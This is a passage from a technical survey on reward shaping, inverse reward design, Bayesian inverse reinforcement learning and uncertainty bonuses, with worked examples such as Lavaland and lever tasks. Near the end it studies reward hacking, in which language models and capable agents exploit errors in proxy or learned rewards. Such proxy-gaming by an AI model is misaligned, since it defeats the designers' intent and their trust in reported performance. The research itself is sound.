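Early in training most episodes fail, so unvisited states look better than familiar ones and the agent explores. Later the sampled success rates settle close to the observed ones. In continuous worlds an agent never visits exactly the same state twice, so the program also counts similar states, giving less weight to those further away. It draws a new reward from the current counts at every update, so stored experience doesn't go out of date.

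The Beta distribution isn't a true posterior, because neighbouring states in an episode are not independent evidence. An agent that stands still for 100 steps in one failed episode would record 100 failures. Ma and colleagues therefore keep only a tenth of the states. On AntStand, in which a four-legged robot must stand up, this gave a final return of 94.9, compared with 45.7 when they kept all the states and 62.9 when they kept a hundredth.

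Ma and colleagues compared their method with ten others on 14 tasks with very sparse rewards, using ten training runs each. Their method had the highest average return on ten tasks, tied for first on two, and came second on the other two, with 170 against 188 on a robot reaching task and 6,738 against 6,829 on the game Montezuma's Revenge. The following table shows six of the tasks. The first column of returns is for soft actor-critic, the algorithm they added their shaping to. The next is for a version of their method that used the observed success rate directly, without sampling.

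| Task | No shaping | Observed rate | Sampled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntStand | 31.6 | 54.5 | 94.9 |
| AntFar | 25.3 | 92.8 | 139.8 |
| HumanStand | 9.9 | 9.8 | 79.8 |
| HumanKeep | 2.5 | 185.0 | 195.8 |
| RobotReach | 156.5 | 110.3 | 170.2 |
| RobotPush | 0.0 | 86.8 | 167.1 |

Sampling clearly matters, even though the noise barely changes the average reward of any state, so its benefit must come from better exploration. The weight λ matters too. On AntStand, the return was 35.7 for λ = 0.2, 94.9 for λ = 0.6 and 3.2 for λ = 1.

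Ma and colleagues argue that the shaping stays consistent with the task because the samples centre on the success rate. That doesn't guarantee that using the success rate as a bonus preserves the optimal policy. Experience removes only the noise, so unlike Marom and Rosman's belief reward, the bonus doesn't fade.

Suppose an agent stands next to a goal worth 1, γ is 0.99, and the shaping reward there is 0.6 per step because nearly every episode that gets this far succeeds. Finishing immediately is worth 1.6. Waiting 100 steps and then finishing is worth 38.6, and the episode still counts as a success, so the shaping reward stays high. The success rate would fall only if the agent waited past the time limit.

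The experiments may not have revealed this flaw. In most tasks the returns were well above 1, which suggests that the agent could keep collecting the true reward. If so, staying in a good state was the right behavior. In Mountain Car the final return was 1, which shows that the car reached the flag but not how quickly. A designer who wants a guarantee could instead use the average success rate as a potential, which would remove the reward for waiting.

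### Advice from language models

Language models can supply advice of all these kinds. Bahrpeyma's survey includes a 2024 method by Bhambri and co-authors that turns a model's plans into shaping rewards, with no guarantee about the optimal policy. In a 2026 preprint, Müller and Kudenko have a vision-language model compare pairs of trajectories and fit a potential to its choices. They claim that this preserves the optimal policy, but Bahrpeyma lists the claim as unverified. The method periodically updates the potential and recomputes the stored rewards to match. In Eureka and Text2Reward, a model writes the whole reward program, which is then selected or refined based on measured task performance.

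If a designer multiplies each state's potential by the model's confidence in it, low confidence weakens the shaping advice without creating a new incentive. Multiplying the shaping rewards by confidence instead can create one. Suppose γ = 1 and the model gives state X a potential of 0 with confidence 0.9, and state Y a potential of 10 with confidence 0.3. Multiplying each shaping reward by the confidence in the state the agent is leaving gives 0.9 × 10 = 9 for going from X to Y and 0.3 × (−10) = −3 for coming back. Each lap earns 6, so the agent may circle forever. Multiplying the potentials gives new potentials of 0 and 3, so a lap earns 3 − 3 = 0.

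A designer without reliable confidence estimates could ask the model for several potentials and give them to Gimelfarb and colleagues' method as separate experts. These potentials could agree closely and still share the same mistake, so it would be sensible to also include a zero potential, as Gimelfarb and colleagues did in their tests. The agent could then learn to disregard the model altogether.

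## Inferring a true reward that is never observed

An agent that never observes the true reward can't test advice against the true returns. It has to infer the reward from what people provide, such as a designer's reward function or demonstrations of the task, and either may contain shaping.

### The designer's reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain inverse reward design with an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function and tests it on maps that contain only dirt and grass, where it works. Later the robot encounters lava, which the engineer never considered. Her function gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that optimizes the function as written may drive into it.

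Her function is a proxy reward, and inverse reward design treats it as evidence about the true one. The better a proxy's behaviour in the training environment scores on the true reward, the likelier the designer is to choose that proxy. To make this precise, let φ(ξ) list the features of a route ξ, such as how many cells of each terrain it crosses, and let w list the reward per feature, so that the route's return is w·φ(ξ). If φ̃ is the average feature list of a robot that optimises the proxy w̃ in training, then

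P(w̃|w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where w is a candidate for the true reward and β says how good the designer is at choosing. The normalising constant Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ̃ᵥ) over every proxy v that she could have written. Bayes' rule multiplies this likelihood by the prior P(w). Without Z, a candidate that gives every route a high return would look well supported.

Z is hard to compute, because each proxy in the sum requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One samples some proxies and adds up exp(β w·φᵢ) over the behaviours they produce, plus a term for the best behaviour under w itself. (The paper prints that last term without its exponential, apparently a slip.) The other sums over routes instead of proxies:

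Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

In this version, the robot infers which rewards would explain the proxy's behaviour, as if it had seen β demonstrations of it.

### Three candidates and an unseen terrain

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over eight cells of dirt and one over four cells of grass. Every candidate reward gives −1 per dirt cell. The designer chooses between two proxies that ignore lava, one giving −3 per grass cell and the other −1. She picks the −3 proxy, so the robot takes the dirt route. With β = 0.5 and equal prior probabilities, the posterior is as follows.

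| Candidate true reward | Dirt route | Grass route | Likelihood of her proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −3, lava −10 | −8 | −12 | 0.88 | 0.468 |
| Grass −3, lava +10 | −8 | −12 | 0.88 | 0.468 |
| Grass −1, lava −10 | −8 | −4 | 0.12 | 0.063 |

The second approximation gives the same posterior here. The evidence counts against the hypothesis that grass is harmless, but it can't distinguish between the first two candidates because the training map has no lava.

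On a new map, the robot can cross two cells of lava or take a detour over six cells of dirt. The posterior-mean reward for a lava cell is −0.63, which is better than dirt, so a robot that plans with the mean crosses the lava. If the first candidate reward is true, it earns −20 instead of the −6 it would have earned on the detour. A robot that plans for the worst candidate takes the detour because −6 is better than −20. If lava is valuable, though, the detour earns 26 less than the crossing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones.

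The Lavaland experiment measured how often a robot entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also had 5% lava. In the easier versions, the robot had an indicator for each terrain. In the harder ones, it had only 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer's proxy was either a linear fit to those numbers or a reward built on a classifier trained to recognise dirt, grass and target.

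Inverse reward design with worst-case planning entered lava less often than literal optimisation of the proxy. Results were about as good with the linear fit as with the indicators. All methods did worse with the classifier, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target. The method also helped when two sensors whose readings matched in training gave different readings for lava, and the robot then headed for a target that both sensors identified. In all these tests, a program simulated the designer and the rewards were linear in the features.

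### Fixing a zero point

As with separate potentials, adding a constant under one candidate can change a worst-case choice. Subtracting 30 from the reward of every route under the candidate that values lava leaves the posterior unchanged, because the factor exp(−30β) appears in both the numerator and Z. But the detour now earns −36 under that candidate. Its worst case is therefore −36, compared with −20 for the lava route, so the robot crosses the lava.

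Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure each candidate's returns from a reference, and compare three choices:

- the initial state, which gets a value of zero under every candidate, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is;
- the proxy's behaviour in training, so an uncertain robot tries to repeat what it did there;
- the logarithm of ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ, which favours routes that compare well with the alternatives under every candidate.

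Subtracting the value of the training behaviour worked best in a preliminary comparison, though the researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation. In the example, that value is −8 under each candidate, or −38 under the shifted one. Subtracting it leaves the detour with 2 under all three candidates and the lava route with −12 under two of them, so the robot takes the detour again, whatever constant was added.

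"Inverse Reward Design" also compares taking the worst candidate reward for a whole route with taking it separately at each step. The stepwise version entered lava less, probably because it needs only one sample per terrain that gives that terrain a low reward, whereas the whole-route version needs a single sample that gives all of them low rewards. However, the stepwise version works badly with shaping. Suppose γ = 1 and two candidates agree except that one includes a shaping potential of 5 at state B. Entering B earns 0 or 5, and leaving earns 0 or −5. The stepwise minimum is 0 for entering and −5 for leaving, so entering and then leaving B totals −5, although it totals 0 under either candidate. A reference for whole routes doesn't prevent this, so the designer has to remove such differences in shaping before taking the stepwise minimum.

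### More proxies and better questions

Further evidence about lava can make caution unnecessary. Ratner and colleagues ask the designer for a separate proxy in each of several environments. They assume that, given the true reward, she chooses each proxy independently, so the likelihoods multiply. Suppose she writes a proxy for the map with the lava shortcut, and it makes the robot take the detour. The probability that lava is valuable falls from 47% to about two in a million. The posterior-mean reward for lava becomes −10, so planning with the mean is safe on this map.

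Ratner and colleagues do plan this way. In one study, 30 online participants designed rewards for five grid worlds, either separately or all at once, and the experimenters tested the results on 100 other grids. Averaged over this study and one with a robot arm, designing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. The participants saw the route the robot should take, so the study tested how well people can write a reward for known behaviour, not whether they would have thought of lava.

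In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the program chooses what to ask. The paper's example is an agent that books flights for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She forgets to penalise overnight flights in her proxy reward because the best flight in training is a nonstop one in the daytime. The proxy shows which flight she likes best but not how she ranks the others. The program therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions that lead to worse flights. She prefers the one that picks an $8 daytime flight to the one that picks a $6 overnight flight, so the program learns that she dislikes overnight flights.

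To find such questions, the program maximises the expected information gain:

(entropy of the answer) − (average entropy of the answer if the true reward were known)

The second term rules out questions whose answers would be uncertain only because the user makes mistakes. In the lava example, asking about grass again would gain about 0.12 bits of information, out of 1.28 bits of uncertainty in the posterior. No question about the original map can provide any information about lava. The flight example works because overnight flights were available in training, even though the agent never chose one.

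Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on choices among 100 flights and on a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. After as few as five questions, offering users a few reward functions at a time led to lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, even when the questions were chosen at random. With only one question, larger sets of reward functions worked better. The simulated users answered according to the same probability model that the program used for inference, so the tests are weak evidence of how the method would perform with users who make other kinds of mistakes.

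### Shaping inside the proxy

A designer's proxy reward often includes shaping. If the shaping is potential-based and its potential is zero at the end of the episode, the robot behaves in training as it would without the shaping. The features φ̃ and the posterior therefore stay the same, so inverse reward design does not need to detect such shaping.

A plain bonus is different. In the earlier two-state task, a bonus of 5 for entering B makes an agent shuttle forever instead of walking to the goal. The designer wants only the goal, worth 10, but adds the bonus to speed up learning. Suppose she could have written the proxy with or without the bonus, and the robot considers two possible true rewards: the goal alone, or the goal plus 5 for every entry into B.

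| True reward | Walk to the goal | Shuttle | Likelihood of the proxy with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 9 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Goal plus 5 per entry into B | 14 | 26.3 | 0.998 |

With β = 0.5, the evidence favours taking the bonus literally by about 91 to 1. The model assumes that the designer foresaw the shuttling, so a designer who wanted the robot to reach the goal would not have chosen a proxy that prevents it. Inverse reward design allows for the proxy being wrong in situations that training didn't include, but it treats the behaviour the proxy produces in training as intended.

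A designer who tests with a weak learner may never see the shuttling. Inverse reward design allows any model of how the agent responds to a proxy, so one remedy is to model the learner she actually watched. If that learner walked to the goal under both proxies, her choice between them carries no information about the true reward, so the probabilities stay at their prior values.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a related mistake, in which a proxy rewards a useful intermediate state in its own right. In its main example, the agent earns a large reward for reaching the real goal but is then kept in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the intermediate state, an agent that maximises its average reward stays in the intermediate state. A potential doesn't have this effect, because it adds no overall reward for staying.

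### Demonstrations cannot reveal a potential

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour instead of from a written reward function. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a prior on reward functions and updated it on an expert's actions. They assumed that the expert chooses an action more often the higher its optimal Q-value. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes the likelihood of one choice as

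P(a|s,R) = exp(c Q\*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(c Q\*(s,b))

where the sum covers all actions b in state s, and c measures how reliably the expert picks the best one. Potential-based shaping changes Q\*(s,a) to Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s). This multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−cΦ(s)), which cancels. R and its shaped version therefore give the same probability to every possible set of demonstrations.

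In the two-state task, finishing from B is worth 1.9 more than turning back, with or without a potential of 5 at B. For c = 1, the expert therefore finishes from B 87% of the time under either reward. Since the expert behaves the same way under both, the posterior odds between the two rewards equal the prior odds, even after a thousand demonstrations.

The prior can favour either the plain or the shaped reward. The plain version's transition rewards are 0 for entering B, 0 for turning back and 10 for finishing, while the shaped version's are 4.5, −5 and 5. Under a normal prior with standard deviation 5, which penalises squared rewards, the shaped version is 1.8 times as probable as the plain one. Under a Laplace prior proportional to exp(−|r|/5), which penalises absolute sizes and so favours a few large rewards, the plain version is 2.5 times as probable as the shaped one. More data would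 not change either ratio.

Ramachandran and Amir's formula doesn't have this symmetry. They write the posterior as proportional to exp(c ΣQ\*) times the prior, treating the normalising constant as if it were the same for every reward. A single walk to the goal then favours the plain reward by e⁵, or 148 to 1, only because the shaping lowered the Q-value at B. The formula also favours adding a positive constant to all rewards, although demonstrations can't reveal such a constant in an endless task. However, they consider only rewards that depend on the state alone, which excludes most potential-based shaping by assumption, because it also depends on the next state.

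### Planning with the mean reward

If the per-state likelihood doesn't determine the shaping, each candidate reward in the posterior may include a different potential. As shown earlier, these differences don't affect which policy has the highest expected return. The prior on the potential doesn't affect which policy is best either, if it is independent of the rest of the reward.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the posterior-mean reward minimises the expected loss in value. They state this for every norm, meaning every standard way of combining losses at different states, but the proof establishes it only when one adds the losses up or looks at a single state. It can fail if one counts only the largest loss. Suppose two rewards are equally likely and the agent faces a choice in each of two states:

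| Choice | Loss under reward 1 | Loss under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, action a | 1 | 0 |
| State 1, action b | 0 | 1.1 |
| State 2, action c | 0 | 1 |
| State 2, action d | 1.1 | 0 |

The posterior-mean reward favours actions a and c, which each have an average loss of 0.5. The largest loss for this pair is 1 under either reward. For a and d, the largest loss is 1.1 under reward 1 and 0 under reward 2, an average of only 0.55. The theorem holds as stated for an agent that starts in one known state.

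According to the *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* survey, Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean can lead to a policy that contradicts the expert, and they prefer the single most probable reward. This can happen because a noisy model of the expert leaves some probability on rewards that make the expert's choice a mistake. Suppose action a is either better than b by 0.2 or worse by 2, with equal prior probabilities and c = 1, and the expert chooses a. The posterior probability that a is better is then 82%, but the mean reward favours b, because wrongly choosing a loses 2 while wrongly choosing b loses only 0.2. The average loss is 0.36 for a and 0.16 for b. Contradicting the expert is the better decision here if the model of the expert is right, but not if the model underestimates how reliable the expert is.

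### Ambiguities that change the policy

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows what remains unknown about the reward after unlimited data of different kinds. If every state is reachable, unlimited data from an expert who follows the likelihood above determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and redistribution, which changes how an action's reward depends on the next state but keeps its average the same.

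| Evidence | What remains unknown | Optimal policy in the same environment | Optimal policy with new transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of an expert with this kind of noise | Potential; redistribution across next states | Determined | Can change |
| The full policy of a perfect expert | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal | Determined | Can change |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of routes | Rewards of impossible transitions | Determined | Determined unless those transitions become possible |
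| Error-free comparisons of parts of routes | In some tasks, everything but the order and sign of rewards | Can change if outcomes are random | Can change |

Noise helps in the third row because, as with demonstrations, error rates show how far apart rewards are, while error-free comparisons give only their order. In a one-step task, an agent that knows only that outcomes rank 0, then x, then 10 can't determine whether to prefer x to an even chance of 0 or 10. It should gamble if x is 3 but not if x is 6.

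Even perfect data from one environment may not determine the optimal policy in another. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. A reward of 2 for reaching either is indistinguishable from 4 for X and 0 for Y, since both average 2. If the action leads to X nine times out of ten in the new environment, the averages become 2 and 3.6. An agent with a sure alternative worth 3 should then decline the action under the first reward and take it under the second. The paper proves that wherever the transitions differ, redistributing reward among outcomes while preserving the old averages can give actions any average reward in the new environment. Adding a potential-based shaping term doesn't change the optimal policy there, provided that the discount factor stays the same.

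An agent that maximises expected return under its posterior is therefore optimal relative to that posterior. If the model of the person is correct and the prior doesn't exclude the true reward, the posterior narrows with more evidence to the rewards that explain the evidence equally well. If those rewards agree about what to do where the agent acts, it reaches the true optimal policy. Otherwise, its policy will always depend on the prior. In the lava example, any number of lava-free maps would rule out harmless grass but leave the two values of lava at 50% each. The mean reward for lava would then be 0, so the robot would still cross it.

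### Wrong models of the designer

All these inferences depend on a model of how people choose, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models are wrong in most applications. Some errors are mild. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a wrong estimate of an expert's randomness only rescales the inferred reward, as long as the rescaled reward is among the candidates the learner considers. For example, an expert who is twice as consistent as the learner assumes looks like one with rewards twice as large, and doubling the rewards doesn't change the best policy. If the expert is slightly mistaken about the objective, the inferred reward works in new environments about as well as the expert would.

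That result assumes that some reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* allows other departures from the model and concludes that very mild ones can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

A robot can infer the wrong reward if it assumes the wrong discount factor. Suppose a person with γ = 0.8 can have a prize worth 6 now or one worth 10 after three steps. The delayed prize is worth 5.12 to them, so their choices show a preference of 0.88 for the immediate one. A robot that assumes γ = 0.95 values the delayed prize at 8.57, so it explains the preference by inferring that the small prize is worth 9.45. If the delay later falls to two steps, the person would wait, since 6.4 is more than 6. The robot takes the small prize, because it values the delayed one at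 only 9.03.

The robot can also be wrong about which options people had, a problem that Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied in 2021. In inverse reward design, the options affect the inference through Z. If the interface in the lava example had offered only the proxy with −3 for grass, the designer's choice would have carried no information, and the probability that grass is harmless should have stayed at 33% instead of falling to 6%.

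Researchers can add detail to the model of the designer by hand or try to learn it from data. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest allowing for systematic errors by the designer, which their own model leaves out. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against every proxy that is correlated strongly enough with the true reward. This requires an assumption about that correlation, but it doesn't require modeling the designer or inferring a reward.

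### How much a fixed proxy must contain

A capable agent can exploit errors in a proxy reward that a weaker agent would never find. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to be safe to maximise. They assume that rewards depend only on outcomes, and that the agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

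They define performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† that lies between two benchmarks, V₀ and V̄. V₀ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information. They compare such a policy to an untrained robot that falls over and lies still, so it achieves nothing but does little harm. V̄ is the best expected true reward from competently optimising a reward function chosen without any information. They expect V̄ to be much lower than V₀, because a highly capable robot might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

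Their main theorem says that the agent can stay above the threshold only if

information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Each outcome has some probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the largest of these probabilities. σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward that goes with V̄, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two coin flips with the given probabilities of heads. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. If each is attainable with probability one in a million, the proxy has to identify about a million good outcomes for the agent to find one it can reach.

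The bound can be small or very large. With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and p = 10⁻⁶, it is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive amount by supposing that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a plan would have to list millions or billions of outcomes. With V† = 0.5, D alone would reach one terabyte only if V̄ + σ̄/2 were about 2^(−16 trillion).

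The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one gives no information about another. People's preferences are not independent in this way. A second theorem allows whole groups of outcomes to share a reward, and the number of groups then replaces the number of outcomes. The paper argues that the number of groups would still be very large in practice, but this argument relies on further assumptions about how easy similar outcomes are to reach.

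Under these assumptions, Bayesian inference doesn't avoid the bound. The posterior-mean reward that a robot computes from a proxy can't contain more information about the true reward than the proxy did. The proof starts with the case where the agent's reward function is already the expected true reward given what the designer communicated. The theorem doesn't cover worst-case planning, because such planning doesn't maximise the expectation of a single reward function.

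Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting the agent can help. If some uninformed policies turn out better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy and a penalty for straying from the uninformed policies that together let the agent do better than V₀. The proof gives no method for finding either one. The main theorem applies to a proxy that people fix before the agent learns about its environment. The paper leaves open whether an agent could avoid catastrophe by continuing to ask people what they want.

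## Adding or subtracting reward in proportion to uncertainty

Some methods add reward where the reward posterior has a wide spread, so that the agent tries what it doesn't yet understand, while others subtract reward there so that the agent keeps away. In general, neither adjustment is potential-based. Whether to add or subtract depends on whether acting will reveal the true reward.

### Two bounds on the loss

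Let R̂(s,a) be the estimated reward for taking action a in state s, and σ(s,a) the standard deviation of the posterior around it. Suppose the agent knows the transitions and the true reward always lies within kσ of R̂. Let J(π) be the true return of a policy π, Ĵ(π) its return under R̂, and U(π) the expected discounted uncertainty along its path, E[σ₀ + γσ₁ + γ²σ₂ + …]. Then J(π) and Ĵ(π) differ by at most kU(π).

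An optimist chooses the policy π⁺ that maximises R̂ + kσ. If π\* is the policy with the best true return, then

J(π\*) ≤ Ĵ(π\*) + kU(π\*) ≤ Ĵ(π⁺) + kU(π⁺) ≤ J(π⁺) + 2kU(π⁺)

The first and last steps use the assumption about kσ, and the middle one holds because π⁺ is the best policy under the optimistic reward. Therefore π⁺ falls short of the optimal policy by at most 2k times the uncertainty along its path.

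A pessimist chooses the policy π⁻ that maximises R̂ − kσ, and the same reasoning gives

J(π⁻) ≥ Ĵ(π⁻) − kU(π⁻) ≥ Ĵ(π\*) − kU(π\*) ≥ J(π\*) − 2kU(π\*)

The pessimistic agent loses at most 2kU(π\*), where U(π\*) is the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path. An agent that maximises R̂ alone, with policy π̂, loses at most k[U(π̂) + U(π\*)], so its bound also depends on the uncertainty along its own path.

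Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between an old lever that always gives a reward of 5 and a new one with estimated reward R̂ = 4 and σ = 1. The new lever's true reward is fixed and lies within kσ of R̂, so with k = 2 it is between 2 and 6. An optimistic agent adds kσ to R̂, values the new lever at 6 and pulls it, while a pessimistic agent subtracts kσ, values it at 2 and stays with the old one. The table shows each agent's discounted loss for γ = 0.9.

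| Can the agent see what it earns? | New lever's true reward | Optimist's loss | Pessimist's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Yes | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| No | 2 | 30 | 0 |
| No | 6 | 0 | 10 |

If the agent sees its rewards, the optimist makes its mistake only once, because pulling the new lever reduces σ to zero and the optimist then returns to the old one. The pessimist never pulls the new lever, so it can lose 1 unit of reward per step forever. If the agent can't see its rewards, the optimist's mistake lasts, and it loses three times as much reward as the pessimist's.

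With feedback, acting reduces the uncertainty along the agent's own path, which is what the optimist's bound depends on. Without feedback, the agent can't reduce its uncertainty, but the designer may be able to keep U(π\*) small by collecting evidence about good behaviour beforehand, for example from demonstrations. The pessimist then does well no matter how little anyone knows about bad behaviour.

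### Bonuses from counts and from variance

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, give the agent a bonus that depends on how often it has tried an action. The agent plans with its average transition probabilities and adds

β / (1 + α₀(s,a))

to the reward for action a in state s, where α₀ is the number of times it has tried that action there, plus the prior's pseudo-count. They assume a known reward between 0 and 1, but an unknown reward can fit the same form. A lever with an unknown chance of paying becomes an action that leads to one of two states with known rewards.

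The agent doesn't plan for changes in its belief, so the bonus has to make up for what it could learn. Kolter and Ng show that one more observation changes the predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1 + α₀) in total. For an agent that looks H steps ahead, a bonus with β = 2H² is large enough to cover everything it could gain by updating its belief, so the bonus acts as an upper limit on the value of information. Their theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ the agent is within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but

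O( (|S||A|H⁶/ε²) × log(|S||A|/δ) )

steps, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, compute the bonus from the posterior itself:

β_R σ_R(s,a) + β_P √( Σₛ′ σ²_P(s′|s,a) )

σ_R is the posterior standard deviation of the mean reward, and σ_P is that of each transition probability. Both measure the agent's ignorance, not the randomness of the world, so they shrink with experience even if the world is noisy. The coefficients come from Chebyshev's inequality, which says that a quantity lies within σ/√ρ of its mean with probability at least 1 − ρ. The theory therefore uses k = 1/√ρ for the reward. It multiplies the transition term by a further γ|S|/(1 − γ), because an error in the transition probabilities can affect all later rewards.

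Their theorem concerns the true MDP, provided that it comes from the agent's prior. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the agent follows a policy within 4ε of the best one for that MDP, counting from its current state, on all but

O( Σ C(s,a) / (ε(1 − γ)²) × ln(1/δ) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) )

steps. C(s,a) is the number of tries after which the bonus for that action falls below ε(1 − γ)²/4.

The impatient caterpillar (γ = 0.5) shows how the two goals differ. The reward at the bush has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 45, so an optimist with k = 3 values a meal there at 150 and crosses to it. After one meal it knows the true reward and acts optimally from then on. But the trip is worth only 13.6 on average, while the Bayes-optimal plan of staying on the weed is worth 42. Both theorems allow such a trip because neither limits how much the agent loses during the exceptional steps.

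The guarantee also covers only how well the agent does from its current state. If an agent explores its way into a pit it can't leave, every policy from there on is equally good, so the guarantee holds trivially.

The number C(s,a) depends heavily on the prior. With five states, two actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, Sorg and colleagues' formula requires about 92 trillion tries of each action if the prior treats every action separately and allows any transition probabilities. If the agent knows that the world is deterministic, one try is enough.

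Their experiments show a similar contrast on a practical scale. On a five-state chain with an unstructured prior, an agent using the variance bonus earned a total reward of 3,465 over 1,000 steps, compared with 3,462 for a bonus proportional to 1/√n, 3,430 for 1/n and 3,078 for no bonus. The best possible policy earns 3,677. The standard errors are 20 to 50, so the three bonuses performed about equally.

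The second task was Hunt the Wumpus, in which the agent explores a 4 × 4 cave with hidden pits and has one arrow to kill a monster. The agent feels a breeze when it is next to a pit and smells a stench when it is next to the monster. It earned 0.508 per game with the variance bonus, 0.293 with the 1/n bonus, 0.291 with the 1/√n bonus and 0.266 when it planned without a bonus. One sensation changes the agent's beliefs about several cells, and the variance bonus changes with them, whereas a count-based bonus falls only for the action just taken. When a count-based bonus was large, the agent mostly turned in circles, which was safe but taught it nothing. Sorg and colleagues tuned each bonus separately and gave every agent the true prior, so the test doesn't show what happens with a wrong prior.

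### When a bonus fades too early or too late

Neither bonus preserves the optimal policy while it is large. The bonuses become harmless because the optimistic agent's loss depends only on uncertainty along its own path, which shrinks each time the agent travels it. Once 2kU(π⁺), counted from a state the agent visits, is smaller than the smallest gap in value between an optimal and a suboptimal action, the agent must be choosing an optimal action in that state. Large bonuses may remain on actions it no longer tries, but they do no harm because those actions look worse even with the bonus included.

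This argument fails if the bonus shrinks too quickly, before the estimate is reliable. Suppose one lever is known to pay 0.7 per pull on average, and another pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. The agent estimates the second lever's value as its average payout so far plus a bonus that depends on n, the number of times it has pulled that lever. There is a 1 in 16 chance that the first two pulls pay nothing. A bonus of 1/n then gives an estimate of 0.5, so the agent abandons the better lever forever. A bonus of 1/√n gives about 0.707, so the agent pulls it again.

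The sampling error of an average of n samples shrinks like 1/√n, so a bonus that shrinks faster eventually falls below it. Kolter and Ng prove that for any bonus of at most β/nᵖ with p above 1/2, there is a task in which the agent stays suboptimal forever with probability of at least 0.15. This applies to their own bonus, and the Bayes-optimal policy can miss the true optimum in the same way. The loss in their construction is small. With β = 2.5 and p = 1, the lever the agent abandons is better by only about 0.019 per pull. A strong but wrong prior does more harm, because its pseudo-count reduces the bonus from the start. In their simulations, a large misspecified prior clearly slowed learning.

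A bonus can also last too long. In Kolter and Ng's chain task H is 6, so the theorem requires β = 72, but the best value in practice was 2.5. With β = 72 the bonus for an action stays above 0.1 until the agent has tried it about 719 times, compared with 24 times for β = 2.5. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* observes that algorithms with guarantees about the true MDP often over-explore and earn little reward for a long time. Researchers have seldom tested such algorithms, or have made them practical by tuning their parameters, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

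### Penalties when the true reward stays hidden

A penalty for uncertainty is meant to change the optimal policy. It doesn't fade as the agent acts, because acting brings no evidence about the true reward. If the posterior is correct, the penalty lowers the expected return whenever it changes the choice. Suppose the new lever's estimate were 5.5 instead of 4. An agent planning with the mean would choose it over the old lever's 5, but a penalty of 2σ lowers its score to 3.5. A designer who applies the penalty gives up 0.5 per pull on average to avoid the risk of a bad lever.

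A second reason for a penalty is that R̂ is often a fitted estimate rather than a true posterior mean. An agent that searches for the highest estimate tends to find one that is too high. Suppose it must choose among sixteen answers. One is familiar and has an estimate of exactly 1, which is correct. The other fifteen are worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation σ of 1. The agent picks a worthless answer 93% of the time, but only 2% of the time if it first subtracts 2σ from each estimate. A correct prior would also have reduced those fifteen estimates. If all sixteen answers had the same σ, the penalty would not change the agent's choice.

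This problem arises when developers train language models on human feedback. They fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This second step uses only the scores, so generating more answers provides no new information about what people would have preferred. The language model may learn to write answers that score well without being better, which researchers call reward hacking.

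Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, apply a penalty to a process reward model, which scores an unfinished solution by the probability that it will lead to a correct answer. Their system, BayesianPRM, has 20 small scoring networks, or heads, on top of one shared language model. It starts with equal weights and adjusts them in two steps:

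1. It gives more weight to heads that predict success rates well. On held-out problems, 16 attempts to finish each partial solution show how often it leads to a correct answer, and Bayes' rule compares each head's prediction with that count. A small network learns to predict the resulting weights for new problems.
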